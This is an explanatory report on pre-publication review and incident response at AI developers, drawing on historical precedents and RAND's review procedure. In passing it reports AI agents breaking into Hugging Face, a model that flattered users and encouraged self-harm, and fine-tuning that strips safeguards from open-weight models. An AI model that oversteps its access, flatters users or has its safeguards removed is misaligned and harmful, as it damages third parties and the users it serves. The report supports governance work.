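# Publication review and incident response planning at AI developers

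## What are publication review and response planning, and what do they protect against?

Publication review is the check an AI developer makes before releasing research outputs such as papers, datasets or trained models. Reviewers consider whether outsiders could use the work to do harm, then decide whether to publish all of it, publish part of it, delay it, share it with only a few people, or withhold it. Response planning means writing down in advance who will do what, and in what order, if the developer suspects that an attacker has broken in or that one of its own systems is doing damage.

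It makes practical sense to treat publication review and response planning together because reviewers cannot foresee every use of a result, and when they miss one, the developer has only the response plan to rely on. How much the plan can then achieve depends a good deal on what the reviewers allowed to be published.

### Six sentences from 2023

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommends both safeguards. The paper comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and is aimed at a wide audience. It sorts catastrophic risks into deliberate misuse, races between competitors, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. Publication review and response plans are among its ten suggestions for dealing with organisational accidents, along with appointing a chief risk officer and hiring "red teams" to attack a system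 and find its faults.

AI companies hold information, including their models and research, that would be dangerous if it spread. In publication review, an internal board could assess research for dual-use applications and decide whether to publish it. Developers should offer structured access to their most powerful systems instead of open-sourcing them. Structured access lets people use a model under the holder's conditions without receiving the model itself.

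Companies should have plans for responding to security incidents, such as cyberattacks, and safety incidents, such as AIs "behaving in an unintended and destructive manner". Organisations with good safety records commonly have such plans. The plans often identify likely risks, set out steps for managing an incident, assign roles, and cover communication.

The recommendations go no further than this, and they lack details a company would need to follow them. They do not specify who should sit on the board, what test it should apply, whether the chief executive may overrule it, or what observation should start the response plan. They are also weaker on the board, which "could" review research, than on the plans, which companies "should" have. None of this is a serious fault in a survey of every way AI might cause a catastrophe, but a company would have to design both safeguards itself.

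### The terms

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 case in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) applies the idea to research findings, using the shorter name "infohazards". In a paper of their own, Hendrycks and colleagues kept an invented story about bioterrorism vague to avoid giving anyone ideas, and told readers they had done so. Information hazards are hard to deal with because the information can't be corrected like a false claim, and making it more accurate makes it more dangerous.

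Capability research enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same with less computing power. For example, a training method might halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Many cases are less clear. Developers often adjust a model to suit users' preferences, which reduces toxic language and so looks like safety work. But users also prefer a smarter assistant, and the same adjustment improves the model's reasoning and coding. A reviewer who sorted papers by their stated purpose would miss these capability gains.

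A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Open weights are weights that anyone can download, like those of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not customers ever get access to it. For example, engineers might have an unreleased model write code for its successor. A publication review may never cover such a model, because the company isn't publishing anything, but an accident with it would still call for a response plan.

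### What a developer can take back

Developers usually have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) examines what options exist for releasing research and when each is appropriate, and notes that even the default in AI is often not the most open option. The options differ in what outsiders receive and in what the developer can do about it later.

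| What the developer releases | What outsiders then hold | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An idea, in a talk or a conversation | Knowledge of what to try | Ask people to keep quiet |
| A paper | A method, with evidence that it works | Correct or retract the official version |
| Code | A working implementation | Delete the public copy; offer fixes that users may ignore |
| Data | Material for training or testing other models | Stop further downloads |
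| Weights | The model itself | Ask hosting sites to delete it |
| Access to a hosted model | Answers to their requests | Monitor, restrict, alter or shut down the service |

Hosted access is the only form of release that a developer can reverse in any strong sense. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke someone's access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to tools, and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

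Developers can give outsiders different levels of access to a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to services that let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples. The company keeps the weights in all of these cases. At the next level, users can download the weights. At the last, the company also releases the training data and code and places no restrictions on use.

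Taking weights down from a hosting site makes them harder for casual misusers to get, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone saved or reposted. Closing a hosted model does not erase the answers that users have already kept. Some users may have trained a smaller model to imitate those answers, a technique called distillation, and the developer cannot switch that model off.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses most of its ability to see how the model is used. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), it can look for indirect signs of misuse in abuse of its own comparable hosted models, modified versions posted publicly, and warnings from other companies. It can also try to embed a fingerprint in the weights so that models derived from them are traceable. These methods can reveal some kinds of misuse, but they don't restore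 most of the lost visibility.

Irreversible releases are not all equally dangerous. An idea is as hard to recall as a set of weights, but using it may still take skill, data and a great deal of computing power, whereas downloaded weights are a finished product. Irreversible release also has benefits that conditional access cannot fully match. People can run an open model privately, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and examine it without asking permission. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that R1's release made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. A review board has to weigh these benefits against the risk of a mistake it could not undo.

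### How a release does harm

The most obvious harm is misuse, where someone uses a released result to hurt people. This is already happening with open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Any company's internal review is limited in preventing misuse, because even if nine of ten groups decline to release a dangerous result, the tenth can still release it. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point about a hypothetical biology model, where the least cautious research group determines the outcome.

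Publication can also do harm without a malicious reader, by speeding up development across the field. When a company publishes a better training method, its rivals can build stronger systems sooner, and everyone has less time to make those systems safe. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that research can inadvertently accelerate AI development and add to competitive pressure. This harm has no identifiable victim or date, so a board that looks only for misuse will miss it. Counting it as a harm also assumes that slower progress would be better, which many researchers dispute.

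A model can also be stolen or leaked, which releases it without anyone's approval. A copied model works as well as the original, and a thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But a theft can go unnoticed or unannounced, and the report cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

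A publication board cannot prevent theft, but it can influence how many people hold a copy of a model. In Hendrycks and colleagues' fictional bioterrorism story, a startup shares its model only with approved researchers, and within weeks the whole model is on the internet. Giving copies to a limited group restricts the number of users but adds places from which the model can leak. A developer avoids adding those places if it keeps the model on its own servers and answers users' requests from there.

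### Attacks and malfunctions

Response plans have to cover both security incidents and safety incidents. In a security incident, someone attacks the developer, perhaps to steal model weights or read internal messages, as when intruders got into Microsoft's email systems. In a safety incident, the AI system itself acts in ways its developer did not intend.

In a small safety incident at OpenAI, researchers were training a language model to write helpful, uplifting text when they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward during a code cleanup. The reward is the score that determines which outputs a model learns to produce more often, so the model learned the opposite of what they wanted. Overnight it turned to hate-filled and sexually explicit text, and Hendrycks and colleagues stress in their retelling that nothing halted it. The programming error was ordinary, but the researchers had no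 trigger, meaning an agreed observation that would have stopped the run while they slept.

The distinction matters because it affects what staff must do first. They must close off an intruder's way in and find out what the intruder took, knowing that the intruder may change tactics in response. If a system malfunctions, the staff must quickly stop it and work out how far its actions reached. A single event can be both kinds of incident, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, which was a safety incident for OpenAI and a security incident for Hugging Face.

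### Lessons from reactors and aircraft carriers

The idea that an AI company should have a response plan comes from research on high reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems but have "less than their fair share of accidents" (Reason, 2000). *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) traces the idea to Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators, who studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid. Reason wrote that such organisations are constantly preoccupied with the possibility of failure. They study near misses, encourage staff to report mistakes, and rehearse for surprises.

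Dietterich applies this to AI because a human organisation deploys every AI system, so in high-risk uses the people and the system have to be reliable together. Hendrycks and colleagues add an argument from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee all the ways the parts will interact. If he is right, a developer should put much of its effort into keeping small accidents from growing into large ones, which is part of what a response plan is for.

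It is unclear how well these organisations' practices transfer to AI developers, who have no theory of their models comparable to nuclear engineers' well-established theory of how a reactor works. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) also lists limited learning by trial and error as a trait of these organisations, whereas AI companies rely on it heavily. Even staged release, the cautious method that OpenAI used for its language model GPT-2 in 2019, consists of releasing a smaller version and watching what people do with it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that AI will require more than these practices.

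The other borrowed idea is layered defence, usually drawn as slices of Swiss cheese, an image Reason proposed to explain medical accidents. Each barrier between a hazard and a patient has holes, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that these holes open and close at random, so harm follows only when they line up. Stacking different barriers makes that unlikely. Publication review and response planning are two such barriers with different weaknesses. Reviewers may fail to foresee a harmful use, and responders may fail to notice an incident or act too late.

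The picture makes the defender look safer than it is in two respects. It attributes accidents to chance, whereas an attacker looks for the holes and will try to line them up. It also works best when the layers fail independently, and here they don't, because a board that approves an open-weight release also removes most of the response team's options.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Casper and colleagues recount that outside evaluation after the release found that the new version was excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users, and that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Affirmative safety* that emergency plans include a protocol for cutting off access to a dangerous model in this way. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which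 it released with open weights in August 2025 and which people came to download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues do not claim that this model has a comparable fault. If someone found one, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but the old copies would still work.

OpenAI therefore had to do more of its checking before the release. It fine-tuned versions of the model for harmful purposes, as an adversary might, and reported that these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability.

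## Where does the idea of reviewing AI research before publication come from?

Scientists argued about withholding dangerous results long before language models existed. Physicists tried to withhold results on nuclear fission in 1939, and cryptographers, virologists and computer security researchers later faced similar decisions. AI developers have borrowed from all these fields, most visibly in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months.

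### Fission, 1939–40

In January 1939, news spread among physicists that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one neutron, the reaction could sustain itself, and that Germany might use it to build a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists might have to keep such a result out of the journals.

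The following month, Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's teams at Columbia University detected the extra neutrons. They sent their papers to the American journal *Physical Review* and asked it to hold them. Joliot-Curie's team had found the same thing and published it in *Nature* on 18 March. Joliot-Curie declined to join the pact, so the Columbia physicists gave up and published too. In April, the Paris team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. Within days, German scientists wrote to their government about uranium.

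A second attempt to restrict publication worked better. In June 1940, *Physical Review* printed the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British physicists protested. By that summer, the American physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of the National Research Council before printing them. The committee relied on authors to agree, and they generally did. Glenn Seaborg's team submitted its paper on the discovery of plutonium in early 1941, and it came out in 1946 with its original submission date.

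The committee had two advantages over Szilard. War had begun in Europe, and Breit needed the cooperation of a few editors instead of a promise from every laboratory. How much the silence slowed Germany is unclear. Columbia held back Fermi's finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor, and German physicists wrongly ruled graphite out, but historians disagree about how much that mattered. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded from their absence that the Allies must be working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin.

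AI developers could still copy the practice of recording submission dates. The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, notes that researchers who hold back a discovery for fear of misuse may lose credit for it, because they can't register the idea without publishing it. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend that AI labs keep withheld findings in private, time-stamped repositories.

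### Cryptography around 1980

In the mid-1970s, academics began publishing strong methods of encryption, a subject the US National Security Agency (NSA) had largely monopolized. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society to warn that publishing such work might break export law. Researchers objected loudly, and the agency's director, Bobby Inman, sought an arrangement they would accept.

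In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended voluntary review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, but authors could refuse. The computer scientist George Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the restraints were unnecessary.

Some researchers did send in papers, and the agency seldom objected. When it did object, it could not always keep the work secret. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish two ciphers that Ralph Merkle had designed there. Xerox agreed, but someone who had reviewed the paper gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

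The NSA had the expertise to recognise a dangerous paper, but it also had an interest in keeping other people's codes weak. Academic cryptography now helps protect online banking and shopping, a benefit that stricter review could have delayed. An AI company that reviews its own research also has a conflict of interest. The Partnership on AI notes that companies gain reputation and market power by publishing, and a competitive advantage by keeping their advances secret.

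### The bird flu papers, 2011–12

In 2011, two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the way people do. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped pay for both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for advice.

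In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. Public health laboratories had good reason to see the full results, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for sending the details securely. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing in full after a delay. The board looked at revised manuscripts in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

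By the time the board took up the case, the groups had finished their experiments and Fouchier had already described his at a conference. The board could only delay the papers or remove parts of them, and removing parts required a system for sharing the full details with selected people, which didn't exist. An AI company can give selected people structured access to a model, but it has no equivalent for a training method that can be described in a paragraph.

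Journals continued to disagree about such work. The Partnership on AI gives the example of a 2018 paper on synthesising horsepox, which a journal published despite microbiologists' concerns that the information could help someone recreate smallpox.

### US policy on dangerous biology

The US government issued its first general policy on dual-use life-science research in March 2012, the same week the advisory board reversed its advice. Parker (2024), in testimony to a US Senate committee, traced the oversight system from a 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism, through the advisory board and a 2017 framework for pandemic pathogens, to a new policy in 2024.

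The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, issued on 6 May 2024, combined the earlier rules and gave institutions a year to prepare. It covered federally funded work on dangerous biological agents from the proposal onwards, and it made researchers, their institutions and funding agencies share the job of spotting risks.

On 5 May 2025, one day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) describes the order as rescinding the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* instead describes it as an instruction to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The replacement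 came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. Before an agency can fund a project that might meet this definition, a single independent body must review it, normally within 90 days. If a funded project unexpectedly meets the definition, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

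The policy's provisions on publication are much weaker. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny for risky manuscripts. The government exerts nearly all its control through funding decisions, before anyone has a result to publish. Many participants at the National Academies' April 2025 workshop said that assessment has to start earlier because dissemination is instantly global and permanent.

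It is too soon to know whether the new system works. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, and the institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. An existing suspension of potentially dangerous research continues until the new system is in place. The American Society for Microbiology has objected that the policy's broad categories could impede the response to future outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. The policy itself states that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would need new legislation, according to a newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026).

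AI companies mostly pay for their own research, so a government can't control it by attaching conditions to grants. The 2026 policy also doesn't cover purely computational biology unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. A company can therefore train a model to design biological agents without approval under the policy, although the policy does cover federally funded researchers who then make a dangerous design in a laboratory.

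### Software flaws

Coordinated disclosure is the only one of these arrangements that became routine. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells whoever maintains it, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The custom grew out of a long dispute in which software companies wanted researchers to keep quiet, and many researchers published everything immediately because companies had ignored their private warnings. A deadline gives companies time to fix the flaw and lets researchers publish even if the companies do nothing. Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for flaws since 2014, normally allows 90 days and then publishes whether or not a fix is ready.

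In 2008, Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Attackers could have used it to send people to fake sites. He told the main suppliers privately, and their engineers met in March and released fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw in August, but the details leaked about two weeks after the release. The secrecy was still useful because network operators had a patch to install by the time of the leak.

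The Partnership on AI explains why this is hard to copy in AI. If someone discovers how to make realistic fake video, it isn't clear whom they should warn, because the technique exploits a weakness in human eyesight, which no company can fix. They could tell people who are building detectors, but anyone can claim to be building one, and checking those claims takes work. Even looking for the right people to tell may reveal that the technique exists.

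### From a 2018 report to GPT-2

AI researchers began to take up these precedents in earnest with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The report followed a workshop in Oxford a year earlier, and its 26 authors came from universities, security organisations and OpenAI. It predicted that AI would make existing attacks such as targeted phishing cheaper and make new kinds possible.

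People often cite the report by Brundage and colleagues as the source of the call for pre-publication review in AI, but its wording was tentative. In their four main recommendations, they asked researchers to take dual-use risks seriously, to warn people who might be affected, and to borrow good practice from fields like computer security. Risk assessment before publication appeared further down, among ideas to explore, and only for "technical areas of special concern". Other ideas on that list were central licensing of access to models and sharing work within limited groups.

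Three of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Two months after the report, OpenAI published a charter saying it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and it acted on this within a year.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model predicted the next word in a text and could continue a prompt for several paragraphs in fairly convincing prose. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

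It then released larger versions in steps. The sizes below are the number of weights in each version. OpenAI at first gave slightly lower figures for the two smallest.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI did alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Published the paper and withheld the full model |
| May | 355 million | Shared larger versions with selected researchers |
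| 20 August | 774 million | Reported on six months of monitoring and research |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Released a tool for detecting GPT-2's output |

Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI watched for abuse and worked with four outside research groups. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. The small difference between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which OpenAI warned was not good enough to rely on alone.

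Outsiders replicated GPT-2 before the last stage of its release, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built his own version and would release it, then changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released theirs on 22 August and put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that if two graduates could do it, a serious attacker could too, and that OpenAI was mainly keeping the model from researchers who wanted to study it.

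In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but little sign that anyone was using it that way. This is weak evidence about staged release, because there was no comparison case in which OpenAI released everything in February. The caution may have been unnecessary, the model may have been too clumsy to interest criminals, or people may have misused it without anyone noticing, since text isn't labeled with the program that wrote it.

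Critics called the exercise publicity. OpenAI had shown the model to journalists before the announcement, and newspapers ran stories about an AI too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company of hype, and others complained that it was exaggerating the risk of an incremental advance. It helped the critics that, in March, OpenAI announced it would change from a non-profit into a hybrid that could pay investors a capped profit (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

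OpenAI certainly benefited from the attention, but that doesn't show its concern was fake. It had written about these risks before it had GPT-2, and a company that only wanted publicity would have had little need to release the full model in November. The criticism of its method is stronger, because OpenAI published a paper explaining how GPT-2 worked and then withheld a model that others could build from that paper. Withholding it could delay them by some months at best. Researchers used some of that time for useful work on detection and misuse, but it is impossible to tell from what OpenAI reported whether the delay prevented any harm.

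### Turning one company's decision into a norm

In early March 2019, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner at which AI researchers acted as review panels for an imaginary company. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe the exercise in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* The panels considered breakthroughs in generating video, in finding software vulnerabilities automatically, and in conversation and reading. For each, they had to decide whether to publish a paper, code, training data and a trained model.

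Participants doubted that one company could suppress a result permanently, since other labs might be close to the same result. They thought it more realistic to delay publication and ask what defenders could do with the time. Many also said it was easier to change a project at the design stage than to finish it and then refuse to publish.

Twenty of the researchers answered a short survey afterwards, a sample that Leibowicz and colleagues call unscientific. Some thought openness was still the best norm in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field was going to restrict publication, it should use common standards rather than have each organisation invent its own.

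The Partnership spent the next two years consulting on such standards and published a white paper in 2021 with six recommendations, two for each group it addressed:

- Individual researchers should disclose more about the possible consequences of their work, and should treat discussion of harmful ones as normal.
- Research leaders should review consequences earlier in a project, and should praise staff who identify bad ones.
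- Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review, and should set up a separate process for papers that raise serious risks.

These are all meant to change habits, and none gives anyone the power to stop a company from publishing, which suits a consortium that depends on its members' goodwill. The Partnership on AI also describes alternatives to GPT-2's open-ended staged release. In a timed release, a developer names the publication date in advance, much as Project Zero does. In an evented release, it waits for an event, such as a rival coming close to the same result. A fixed date would have eased some of the suspicion about OpenAI's motives. The Partnership warns that a company might claim to be publishing responsibly when it is protecting its intellectual property.

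AI conferences had already started asking researchers to consider the ethics of their work. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious, told authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, good and bad, and ICLR, another large conference, adopted a code of ethics for 2021. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) wanted every conference to require impact statements, but feared that they could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research if authors wrote them only after finishing. It suggested that researchers publish the results and social effects they expected before they started the work. It also wanted someone to keep a record of papers rejected as too risky, so that outsiders could check how reviewers were using their power.

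NeurIPS also sent papers that raised concerns to ethics reviewers. In 2020 it rejected only a handful of more than nine thousand submissions on ethical grounds. The next year, it replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. A conference can do little to contain a dangerous result, because authors often post their papers online before reviewers see them. It can still refuse to endorse a paper, which may influence what ambitious researchers choose to work on.

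The best evidence of what researchers wanted is Zhang and colleagues' survey of people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference. They emailed 3,030 researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2. Of the 524 (17 percent) who completed at least part of the survey, 59 percent supported pre-publication review for work with "some chance of adverse impact".

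Most respondents also supported openness in general, but while 84 percent thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22 percent said the same of the trained model. OpenAI had made a similar distinction when it published the GPT-2 paper but withheld the weights. The low response rate is a reason for caution, since people who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Researchers' opinions may also have shifted a good deal since 2019.

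### Which features carry over to AI?

The precedents worked best when few people had the knowledge, when those people accepted someone's authority to decide, or when defenders could use the delay to distribute a fix.

| Case | Could a few people contain it? | Whose decision did people accept? | Was there a fix to distribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1940 | Yes, with the journals' help | A committee of scientists, with a war on | No |
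| Cryptography papers, 1981 | No, any good mathematician could contribute | Nobody's, since authors could refuse | No |
| Bird flu papers, 2012 | Only for some months | An advisory board's, until it reversed itself | Partly, through vaccines and surveillance |
| Software flaws | Usually for weeks or months | The finder's, within a shared custom | Yes, a patch |
| GPT-2, 2019 | For about six months | OpenAI's, though some outsiders ignored it | Only unreliable detectors |

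AI developers can still contain the weights of a large model, because outsiders need either a copy or the money and skill to train their own. Ideas are much harder to contain, because departing employees can take training methods with them and others can quickly rebuild a model once they know roughly what to do, as happened with GPT-2. Publication review is therefore more likely to control weights than methods, and developers who withhold a method should assume that others will eventually learn it.

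AI has no equivalent of the 1940 committee. Companies review their own work, and whether a government could make them accept outside review is a legal question. Researchers would probably resist a security agency in that role, as the cryptographers did. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they trusted various bodies to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Those working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. The Partnership on AI scored 1.89. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, but these more trusted bodies had little say over what companies published.

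Flaws in AI systems can sometimes be fixed. Someone who discovers a way round the safeguards of a hosted model can tell the company that runs it, and the company can change the model for every user at once. Brundage and colleagues proposed exploring responsible disclosure for AI vulnerabilities of this sort, and the software practice applies to them almost unchanged. It works badly for models with open weights, because users may never install a correction. It hardly applies at all to a general advance in what AI can do, because there is no single flaw to repair and no obvious person to tell.

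## How does a pre-publication review work, step by step?

AI developers have no standard procedure for reviewing research before they publish it. The most complete written procedure comes from biosecurity. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) describe the forms, deadlines and scoring rules they drew up to help the Meselson Center, a group at the research institute RAND that studies biological threats, decide which of its own findings to publish. For AI, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a committee to decide when safety researchers may withhold part of their work.

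Together, these two papers describe most of a working procedure: screening, the author's own assessment, triage, expert review, a decision, appeal, a record and a later review. Neither paper has evidence that its procedure prevents harm. RAND's is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, though the team tried the questions on some of RAND's own projects.

### Screening at the start of a project

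At RAND, the project leader fills in the first form while drafting the proposal. The first question is whether the project is likely to uncover a new type of information hazard, produce a new instance of a known type, or make an existing hazard worse. If the answer is "no", the leader can skip the questions that follow. Otherwise, the answer is "yes" or "maybe", and the leader describes the information, the harm it might cause, who could cause it and how bad it would be. The leader also proposes ways to reduce the risk, explains how the team plans to share its results, and lists the benefits, including any unrelated to the hazard. The form usually takes less than half an hour, and managers read it alongside the proposal.

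The obvious weakness is that the project's leader, who most wants it to go ahead, answers the question that decides how closely anyone else looks. An honest answer can also be wrong, since a researcher tidying up training data may not realize that the work will make training much cheaper. Managers must approve a "no", but they know less about the project than its leader. Navaie suggests random checks on the code and data that researchers claim to have released, and a company could check a random sample of "no" answers in the same way.

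AI companies face a further difficulty because much of their research never has a proposal, since an engineer can try an idea in an afternoon. A company could attach the screening question to requests for large amounts of computing power, which would catch large projects but miss small ones with dangerous results.

### The author's assessment and triage

The team fills in RAND's second form within eight weeks of the project's start, and no later than its midpoint, when it has a better idea of what the project is finding. The form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The team estimates how likely various risks are, then answers questions about whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early, or trace it to whoever was responsible. Few researchers know much about these topics, so Atanda and colleagues accept "I don't know" and expect managers to examine those answers more closely.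 The team fills in both forms again at the end of the project, before publication, and managers compare the two sets of answers to look for hazards that nobody expected.

Authors can say exactly what their method does but may misjudge who would abuse it, so someone outside the team should do the triage, separating routine papers from the few that need expert review. At the National Academies' 2025 workshop, several participants favoured a short list of trigger questions. Most research would pass quickly, but a "yes" to a question like "Could this increase virulence?" would send the work to a deeper review. An AI company might ask whether a paper lowers the cost of training a powerful model, shows how to remove safeguards, helps find software flaws, or comes with model weights.

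Trigger questions work badly when the danger is spread over several papers. One workshop participant gave the example of a study that shows how to get from A to B, followed by another that shows how to get from B to C. Each may look harmless on its own, so whoever does the triage needs to know what is already public and what else the company is about to release.

Reviewers also need to see everything that will be released, including the code. Some participants at the workshop thought ready-to-run software was riskier than source code in a public repository, because much of that code is messy and hard to use. Another thought source code could be riskier, since people can adapt it for unintended uses. Both can be true for different users, so it helps to ask who is likely to misuse the work before judging which format is riskier.

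### What expert reviewers ask

A reviewer has five main questions to answer:

- Who could use the result, and for what? A government laboratory may be able to do the work itself, whereas a lone criminal may depend on the paper.
- How much does it add to what is already public? If a competent reader could assemble the same method from existing papers, withholding it achieves little. But gathering scattered information into one convenient place can itself add risk.
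- What skill, money and equipment would misuse take?
- Does a defence exist, and could people put it in place before attackers act?
- What do people lose if the developer keeps quiet?

In 2020, the governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe developed the comparison of attackers and defenders into five factors of their own.

Reviewers tend to neglect the last question because the people who would have benefited from a paper don't know they missed it. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews with biosecurity experts, one expert argued for limiting secrecy and recalled that newcomers to the field can struggle even to define the problem they are meant to solve.

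Experts can also disagree badly. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, described one case at the National Academies' workshop. Twist and Microsoft had found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some of the software DNA companies use to screen orders would miss them. Their report went through a long review before publication. Diggans said that reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk, and that the most cautious tended to have outsized influence because authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied.

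Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that builds AI models of proteins, reported a much easier experience. His company had asked outside reviewers to focus on concrete, immediate risks instead of hypothetical ones, and they agreed without much trouble. This narrower focus may make the process better, or it may just have excluded the risks the reviewers would have argued about.

AI reviewers can often test their concerns directly by running the code on a closed system, measuring how much computing power it saves, or trying to remove a model's safeguards. Biologists have less evidence to work with because they can't responsibly make a suspected weapon to find out whether it works. If AI reviewers also write down their answers before they meet, whoever decides can see how much they disagree, and the most anxious or most senior person has less chance to sway the others.

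### How RAND turns the answers into a recommendation

RAND's scoring has five steps:

1. Score four questions about likelihood and four about consequences from 1 to 5. For likelihood, 1 means almost no chance and 5 means almost certain. For consequences, 1 is negligible and 5 is catastrophic.
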